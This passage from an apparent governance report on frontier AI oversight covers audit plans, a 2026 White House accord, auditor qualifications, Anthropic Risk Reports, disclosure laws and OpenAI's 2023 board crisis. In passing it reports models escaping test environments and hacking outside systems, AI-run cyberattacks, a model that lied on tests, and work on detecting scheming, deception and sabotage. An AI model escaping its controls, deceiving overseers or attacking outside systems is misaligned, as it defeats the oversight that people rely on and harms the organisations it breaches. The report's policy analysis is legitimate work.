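Timing may be the hardest part of the audit plan. Annual audits suit governance, which changes slowly, but frontier AI can change a lot within a year. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An audit plan the board approved in July would have given hacking too little attention by December.

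When a concern arises unexpectedly, auditors can do a narrower, rapid review in six to eight weeks. Even that would have been too slow for OpenAI's Astra model, which went from first warning to release in less than four weeks. Auditors therefore need to do much of their work before anyone knows which model will cause concern. If they have already checked how the company tests for hacking and who can delay a launch, they need only a few days to check whether staff followed the procedure this time. Continuous automated checks could help, but they would also need to be audited.

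Finally, the team needs access to evidence. Gomez and colleagues divide it into four kinds, in rough order of sensitivity.

- Organisation charts, policies and board minutes show who is supposed to be responsible.
- Procedures and system documents show how the safeguards are supposed to work.
- Interviews and incident records show what people do in practice. Audits of Boeing's 737 MAX production found written procedures that staff systematically failed to follow.
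- Logs, test results and the model itself show whether the technical safeguards work.

The last kind is also the most dangerous to share, since a thief could misuse a stolen model. Companies can reduce the danger by giving auditors limited access for a short time and recording what the auditors do. OpenAI did something like this when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, inspect the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should state in their report to the board what they couldn't see and how that weakens their conclusions, and directors should read that part first.

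### The White House accord's four layers

President Trump and leaders of the six companies signed the two-page accord on 29 September 2026. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The accord describes four layers of oversight, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates, which Stan lists.

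| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and deployment | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
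| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three, receive their reports and make sure staff fix problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls must cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that this wording followed incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models got out of their test environments.

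This design is good on paper and close to the three lines model. The board committee hears separately from the people who run the controls, the people inside the company who check them, and an external auditor. If managers tell the committee that monitoring covers 90% of agents' work and the auditor can confirm only 70%, directors will know to ask why.

The internal team could easily end up weaker than the one in the accord. Under the accord, its job is to check that the controls and monitoring work, but the December commitment, as Stan reports it, is to form a team "to monitor model safety". A company could meet that deadline by renaming the engineers who already monitor its models, which would leave nobody checking the monitoring. The accord also doesn't specify who appoints the team's head. If the chief executive does, the team will have the independence problem that Schuett describes.

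### What happens if a company breaks its promise?

There is probably no formal check on what management tells the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may make sense "over time".

A company could keep every promise and meet every deadline, yet reach February without anyone having tested a safeguard or learned anything about its safety. For example, it could hire an auditor on 30 December to give an opinion on a single filter. In January, its managers could write minimum standards that describe what they already do. The board committee could then meet on 29 January and hear that the auditor has started work.

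None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or say what the auditor examined. The committee must make sure staff fix problems, but the accord doesn't give it the power to stop a release while they do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power from other agreements, but a new committee at Meta or SpaceX might have no way to insist on a fix.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. There is a good case for a voluntary approach, because nobody knows yet what a good safety audit looks like, and a law passed this year might lock in bad methods. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. But a voluntary approach is an experiment, and experiments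 are useful only if other people can see the results. The White House could ask each company to publish its auditor's name, the scope of the audit, any evidence it withheld and the date on which the board committee received the report. Publishing these details would reveal no secrets and would make a one-filter audit embarrassing for the company.

### Who is qualified to be the auditor?

The commitments the White House published on 3 December don't name any auditors. The companies can choose groups that know AI or firms that know auditing, but few candidates know both well.

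METR, Apollo Research and Irregular already test frontier models for developers. METR looks for dangerous capabilities, Apollo for scheming and deception, and Irregular for skill at hacking. But a group skilled at testing whether a model can deceive people may never have examined whether a board receives bad news. Schuett notes that METR describes itself as a research organisation, not an auditor.

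Accounting and security assessment firms have the opposite strengths. They know how to sample records, document evidence and resist a client who wants a softer conclusion. Many have also certified AI companies' ordinary information security, such as password controls, but that work provides little evidence about whether a company's model could help someone make a nerve agent.

Desai objects that the accord lacks rules on auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Desai's examples of what can go wrong include a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then judges whether they work, and a favourable report with a narrow scope that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai argues that accreditation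 would be another way to check an auditor's competence.

If accreditation were required for this work, Desai's own firm, Schellman, would gain customers, and small research groups that understand the models better than any accounting firm might not qualify. Desai acknowledges that neither technical nor auditing experience qualifies someone to assess everything, and points to a joint scheme that combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

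The companies could settle the rules on auditor independence now, because other industries have already worked them out. An auditor shouldn't have designed the controls it audits, depend on one client for most of its income or need management's permission to speak to the board. Rules on competence will take longer because there is no good test of it yet, and accreditation today would mostly certify an auditor's ability to audit something other than frontier AI. Until there is a good test, the safest choice is a joint team in which an audit firm examines the company's procedures and AI specialists examine its models, with one report to the board committee.

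### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create an organisation that could set those qualifications, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

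The most detailed account is 李's Chinese-language summary of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, and certify auditors. SAFA's planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already does.

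The companies had first sought a joint framework with the government. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The administration then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a government agency that can reject its rules, and brokers generally can't do business with the public unless they join. SAFA would have no such agency above it, and a company that disliked its standards could leave or never join.

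SAFA's planners also didn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though they could be added later if they developed a sufficiently capable model. Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and give the largest companies power over smaller competitors.

Few people have the right expertise to lead SAFA. Its planners discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as scientific advisers. The planners had not formally approached everyone on their list, and some of those people may no longer have been under consideration. Barnes and Christiano both know the subject well, but Barnes might help write the rules for certifying auditors while METR was a candidate for auditing work, and Christiano might help set the standards that OpenAI has to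 meet. SAFA would need to keep advisers out of decisions that affect their own organisations.

There appears to have been no public sign of a launch since late September. Even if SAFA starts on time, the accord's deadline means the six companies will choose their first auditors before SAFA can certify anyone. They should keep those first contracts short so they can switch once there is a standard for judging auditors.

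### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic already had outside review of its Risk Reports before the accord. A reviewer judges whether Anthropic's argument about the risk is convincing. That depends partly on whether safety controls work, which an accord auditor is supposed to find out, but also on how dangerous the models are and how Anthropic interprets the evidence.

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic gave METR written answers, interviews and responses to a detailed checklist. METR then judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited, mostly without inspecting the sensitive material behind the answers. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team reviewed the report separately. METR later reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report.

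This method protects secrets and can expose weak reasoning, but it depends on staff knowing the right answers. If a reviewer had asked in 2025 whether the biological weapons filters covered all traffic, Anthropic's staff might honestly have said yes. Only someone who could check the systems would have discovered the contractors' unfiltered exchanges. Reviewers of future reports should therefore be able to pick a few important claims and test them directly.

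Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to trigger an outside review of any Risk Report. The trustees also approve the choice of reviewers, so Anthropic can't choose a sympathetic outsider over their objection. The regular briefings the trustees receive should help them decide when to ask for a review.

The trustees' power to request a review has two weaknesses. They get a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so a review will usually begin after the main decision has been made. The power also depends on trustees who aren't specialists in controlling AI to notice a problem in a highly technical document. The trustees had not used it when Anthropic published its August 2026 report, even though that report raised a risk rating.

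Automatic outside reviews would be better. Anthropic could promise one whenever it raises a risk rating, loosens a threshold or discovers that a safeguard has been off for more than a week. The August report would have triggered a review, and the trustees could have spent their time choosing a good reviewer instead of deciding whether to ask for one. They could still request reviews over other concerns.

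### How the EU divides the same work

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's eighth commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The people who provide assurance report to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets companies decide how to organise and staff this work, and they designed their proposal partly to help companies meet the commitment.

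| | White House accord | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary, with no law behind it | Voluntary to sign, but linked to a binding law |
| Responsibility for risks | Doesn't require companies to assign it | Companies must define, assign and document it |
| Internal checks | A team that checks the controls | Internal audit or something equivalent |
| External checks | Every company hires an auditor | Companies have discretion |
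| Who receives the results | An independent board committee | The board or an equivalent body |

The accord is stricter than the code about outside auditors, because every signatory has to hire one, but it is less strict about responsibility inside the company. A company could comply fully with the accord while three executives each assumed that another was in charge of biological risk. The auditor would presumably notice this only if the contract covered how the company assigns responsibility.

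Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so the accord's promise of an external auditor matters more at Meta than at companies that have accepted both. At those companies, one head of internal audit could serve both schemes by checking that someone is responsible for every serious risk and giving the external auditor the evidence. The board committee would then need to ask that person which risks nobody has checked this year and why.

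## What do companies publish about risk, and what do they keep back?

Frontier AI companies publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model. Anthropic also regularly publishes an assessment of the combined risk from all its models. Companies reveal much less about models they use only internally, and the public usually learns of an incident only if the company chooses to announce it. California has required some of these documents since January 2026, but it doesn't specify how much evidence they must contain.

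| Document | What it contains | When it appears | Who approves it | What the company may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Dangerous capabilities and planned safeguards | Always available; updated within 30 days of a major change | The board at Anthropic; leadership at OpenAI | Trade secrets, and details that could harm security or public safety |
| System card | Tests, risks and safeguards for one model | By the day of release | Rarely stated | The same |
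| Risk Report (Anthropic) | Overall risk from the company's models | Every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | The same, plus personal information and anything a law or contract protects |
| Incident notice | What went wrong and what the company changed | When the company chooses | Rarely stated | Almost anything |
| Risk factors for investors | What could make the shares lose value | Before a first share sale, then every year | Most directors must sign the filing | Anything that wouldn't matter to investors |

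Directors are most directly responsible for what a company tells investors. Under American securities law, a director who signs a prospectus containing a serious falsehood can be personally liable, but no frontier AI company appears to ask its directors to sign a system card.

### How a Risk Report differs from a system card

A system card covers only one model. In February 2026, OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving the company or sabotaging its research. OpenAI argued in the card that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need these safeguards because it couldn't work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had no definitive test of that ability, so it relied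 on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

A reader can learn from such a card why the company released the model, but it is less useful for finding out how much risk the company's models create together or whether safeguards the company announced last year still work.

Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports covers every model the company has released, along with any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. For each threat, Anthropic promises to give its evidence, describe its safeguards and estimate how much risk remains. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, describe any important lapses in its safeguards since the previous report, and reconsider decisions it made between reports to use risky models internally.

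The August 2026 report shows why it is useful to publish more than system cards. It covered the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, which didn't belong in any single model's card, and the unreleased Model 2. A company that published only system cards could have left out both.

Risk Reports may also be more candid because admitting to a risk is now less likely to force Anthropic to slow down. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced the company to slow down. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. The current policy is a weaker promise, since it lets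 Anthropic admit that a risk has grown and carry on.

### What Anthropic can redact

Anthropic says its main reasons for redacting a Risk Report are legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, but that there may be others. It promises to show where it has removed something and to try to explain why, though often only in general terms. In one Risk Report of more than 100 pages, Anthropic redacted an appendix and its title, so the table of contents shows only that the appendix exists.

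At least 200 employees can read the unredacted report, which makes it harder to hide something embarrassing. Anthropic's policy also defines a report as "significantly redacted" if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that a report meets this definition.

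That decision requires Anthropic to commission an outside review only if the report also covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research, or if the trust asks for one. In August, Anthropic had not found that any model had crossed the threshold, so even a heavily redacted report would not have required a review without a request from the trust. Anthropic should commission an outside review of every significantly redacted report, whatever its models can do, because a claim about biological weapons can be just as hard for readers to check when the model can't automate research.

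### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus contains about 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's takes up 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

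The prospectus sounds much more alarming than the Risk Report Anthropic published two months earlier. The table's quotations from the prospectus come from Ortutay's article and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The August ratings come from a news report on the stockbroker Webull's website.

| Subject | Prospectus, October 2026 | Risk Report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
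| Misaligned models | They could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Risk is "low", up from "very low" |
| Automated research | Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Risk is low, but Anthropic is less confident than before |
| Measuring the risk | The ability to measure alignment "may decline" | The most concrete tests of automated research no longer register improvements |

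Anthropic also warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is consistent with the rating of "low", because a prospectus covers what could go wrong at any time, whereas in a Risk Report, Anthropic estimates how likely its present models are to cause a catastrophe with its present safeguards. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but that estimate covers AI in general, including systems that nobody has built yet.

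In both documents, Anthropic says it is getting harder to measure what its models can do or whether they are safe. That should worry a director more than the word "existential", because a rating of "low" is reliable only if the tests behind it are.

Companies have good reason to publish long lists of risk factors, because investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, but not over one it disclosed deep in a long document. Anthropic's prospectus therefore lists human extinction, the loss of key staff and local opposition to data centres without estimating how likely each one is. It does include some useful information, such as Anthropic's statement that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. People harmed by such an incident might therefore never receive full compensation.

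Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says a lot about the risks to investors' money but little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to this, but Anthropic chooses what goes into them.

Anthropic has to state on the cover of its prospectus that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. The pressure to be honest comes mainly from the threat of lawsuits. Shareholders in a listed company can also sue over other misleading statements that affect the share price, which could one day include statements in a Risk Report. The risk of being sued could make these reports more accurate, or lead lawyers to remove the frank passages that make them worth reading.

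### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January | No | Yes, with fines possible since August |
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Similar | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market |
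| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and a report on each model | The same | Summaries, where they help people assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials see | Risks from internal use, and incidents | Incidents and some filings | Full model reports and serious incidents |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
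| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts the revenue of affiliated companies toward its revenue threshold, so its main duties almost certainly apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

Under SB 53, each company must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a "transparency report" that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

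SB 53 sets no standard for the quality of the assessment. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks. A company could comply with two vague paragraphs, provided they were true and it had followed its own framework.

The public learns least about internal deployment. Under SB 53, a company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Lawmakers had planned to make this information public, but a late amendment made it confidential, and Californians can't request the summaries under the state's public records law. If Anthropic had published only what SB 53 requires, the public wouldn't have learned about the risks of Model 2.

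Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could check whether the explanation was honest.

### The incidents California doesn't hear about

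SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer has to report the theft only once it leads to death or injury. The thief could have had the model for months by then.

The same problem arises when a model breaks out of a test and hacks another company. If nobody gets hurt, the developer probably doesn't have to report it. The developer would have to report it if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

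Amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a legislative analysis on the California Legislature's website. The harm requirement excluded many of the most useful reports. Aviation regulators study near misses because they reveal dangers before anyone dies, and the state could learn in the same way from a model that escapes without causing harm.

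Companies disclose some of these events voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. But a company that announces such incidents can look more dangerous than one that stays silent, so it needs some assurance that its competitors will have to report theirs too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

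As of December 2026, the public has no official figures on how many incidents companies have reported. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual reports on these incidents in 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. The reports won't be very useful if they give only totals. The state could also say how many incidents involved internal use and how many the developer itself discovered, without naming any company.

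### How SB 53 has worked so far

*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the idea behind SB 53. Officials don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, so the law lets companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose evidence about it. Government is then supposed to check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules.

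Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and say more should follow. They want California to develop better ways to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. They also think officials' early decisions, such as how much detail to expect in a safety framework, will matter for years. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but in the study they call for more scrutiny than either company now faces under Californian law.

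So far, SB 53 has mostly left the public to trust what companies disclose, with little verification. It doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to test a model or inspect the evidence behind a summary. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation of the disclosure rules, and appears to have brought no public case by early December. A $1 million penalty is also tiny for companies of this size. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

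California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out proposals from November for state safety standards, broader incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's training and use. The proposals would also let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. None of this is law yet. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California's bills usually take effect the following January unless lawmakers use a special procedure, such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

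### New York and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. The table shows the deadline and penalties Hochul announced in December 2025, when she reached a deal with lawmakers.

The biggest difference may be a new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the office required every risk summary to include certain facts, such as how long the testers had worked, it could improve disclosure everywhere, because companies would be unlikely to write a worse version for California. Illinois has also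 passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU puts more emphasis on informing regulators. Companies that sign its code of practice promise to send the EU's AI Office a detailed model report, usually by the time they put a model on the market. In it, they describe the model, how they want it to behave, their tests, their safeguards and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They also include any reports from outside evaluators, and they update the model report when the risks change.

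Signatories have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove sensitive details from it. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts public reports in California with disclosures to European regulators. An EU official may therefore know much more about a model than the public does, but a citizen can't tell whether the official has read the report or asked difficult questions about it.

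Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta didn't sign, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show the regulator how it does so.

### Late, missing and thin disclosures

Before California's SB 53, companies sometimes released a model before publishing its model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. The law now requires companies to publish a report on the model by release day, but disputes continue over whether companies have published what they promised.

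Many of the accusations come from the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises and campaigns for stronger rules. The companies reject some of its conclusions.

The Midas Project said OpenAI broke its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards the framework required. OpenAI denied this, calling the framework's wording "ambiguous" and saying the safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of not publishing promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

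In February 2026, Google released a much more capable version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests and found it safe to launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

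**xAI.** The company published its full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a standard test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit wasn't meant for a coding model. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that Zach Stein-Perlman, whose watchdog site had pointed out the breach, accused xAI of breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

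Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law. Gallagher considers this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it sorts risks into levels without committing Anthropic to specific safeguards at each one. Anthropic can therefore break a detailed promise in its voluntary policy without necessarily breaking the law. It still can't legally lie about how it handles catastrophic risk, because SB 53 bans materially false statements on the subject wherever a company makes them, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

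Gallagher lists no failure at Meta, but that isn't evidence that Meta discloses more than the others, because it is harder to tell when a company has broken a vague framework. xAI's breach was obvious because its framework set a numerical limit. OpenAI's looser wording led to an argument that nobody outside the company could settle before the model's release.

Companies can also report their own failures. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days late and that some tests hadn't used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk. Omitting the techniques was the more serious lapse, since it could have made a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates its transparency as relatively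 strong. But outsiders still can't tell how many lapses companies choose not to disclose.

### When is secrecy justified?

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety information private. An attacker could use a description of how a filter works to get around it. A detailed test of biological skills could show which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and how a model helps with them. Published test questions can end up in training data, and later models may score well because they have memorised the answers. Rivals could also copy expensive training methods.

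A company's claims are hard to judge without details. Suppose a company says its filters block 99% of dangerous requests about biology. To judge that number, a reader would need to know how many requests the testers tried, who wrote them, how much time the testers had and what counted as a block. Blocking 990 of 1,000 simple questions is weak evidence that the filters would stop a skilled attacker who spends a week on a single request.

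The company could answer all four questions without helping that attacker much. The dangerous part is the exact wording of the ten requests that got through. Companies should therefore publish their methods and overall results, and keep the requests and answers secret. System cards often omit details of method, so companies are probably withholding some information that they could safely publish.

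Trade secrecy is a good reason to protect training methods, but a much weaker one for hiding test results. A rival gains little from learning that a model failed a safety test, while customers and regulators may need to know. When a company cites public safety to justify a redaction, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether that is the real reason or the company wants to avoid embarrassment.

### How outsiders can check what they can't see

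A company can show the full text to independent reviewers and let them publish their conclusions. Under Anthropic's policy, these reviewers say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any hide information important to a disagreement. They can't reveal confidential details, but they can criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review. This works only if the public trusts the reviewers and the company gives them enough time. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days, which could be too short to test the claims directly.

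California is also preparing to recognise qualified outside verifiers and auditors. According to Moses, one new law creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, with criteria due in May 2027. Another sets up a register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor.

Some information needs to stay secret only for a while. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. When a safeguard fails, an AI company could similarly announce at once that a problem exists, then explain the details after fixing it. This would suit a misconfigured filter or a gap in monitoring, but not instructions for making a weapon, which stay dangerous.

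Confidential reports to the government are more useful if the public knows they exist. California could publish the date each company filed its summary of internal risks, without revealing the contents. Citizens would then know whether a company had missed a deadline, and legislators could ask officials what they had done with the summaries.

Boards can help too, because directors can see material that the public can't. Before a company publishes a system card or a Risk Report, its board safety committee could compare the full and public versions and sign a short statement that the redactions don't make the risk look smaller. This would take a few hours and reveal no secrets. If the statement later proved false, the public would know which directors had signed it.

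## What happened when oversight was tested?

Oversight has faced three large public tests since 2023 and has fallen short in some way each time. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, and his staff and investors brought him back within days. Anthropic removed its promise to pause at about the time the promise might have started to constrain it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

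| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Testing incidents, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What overseers knew | Senior colleagues accused Altman of dishonesty | Managers argued that pausing alone wouldn't make the world safer | No sign that directors knew before July |
| What they could do | Dismiss him | Refuse the change | Require safer testing |
| What they did | Dismissed him and gave almost no reasons | Approved it, if Anthropic followed its own rules | OpenAI's safety committee oversaw a review; no public account from Anthropic's or Meta's board |
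| What followed | He returned, and most of them left | Anthropic disclosed more about risk and promised less | OpenAI paused some training and changed its rules for stopping a test |

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In 2023 a charity's board controlled OpenAI, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote on who its directors were. Altman was one of the six directors, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the chair. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who later joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC); Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Those four were a majority, so they could lawfully dismiss Altman without asking anyone else.

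| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | The four directors dismiss Altman, saying he has not been "consistently candid" with them. Mira Murati, the technology chief, takes over temporarily, and Brockman resigns |
| 19 November | Talks about Altman's return fail, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch |
| 20 November | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to go. Sutskever signs their letter |
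| 21 November | The board agrees to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever give up their seats, and D'Angelo stays |
| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI publishes a summary of an outside review, and Altman rejoins the board |

The directors told the public very little at the time. More came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission went to trial. RTÉ reported that Sutskever testified he had spent about a year gathering evidence for directors that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour, not any one event.

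Toner also said she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reported that this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not knowing much. McCauley described reports of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she said there were growing doubts about whether the charity's board was really overseeing the business.

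Murati, who was not on the board, gave a similar account. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and blamed "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

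Four people who had worked closely with Altman gave broadly matching accounts, so it is hard to attribute the dismissal to one director's grudge. But they gave that evidence in a lawsuit brought by Musk, a competitor, whose lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims concerned OpenAI's mission, so the outcome doesn't settle who was right about Altman's honesty.

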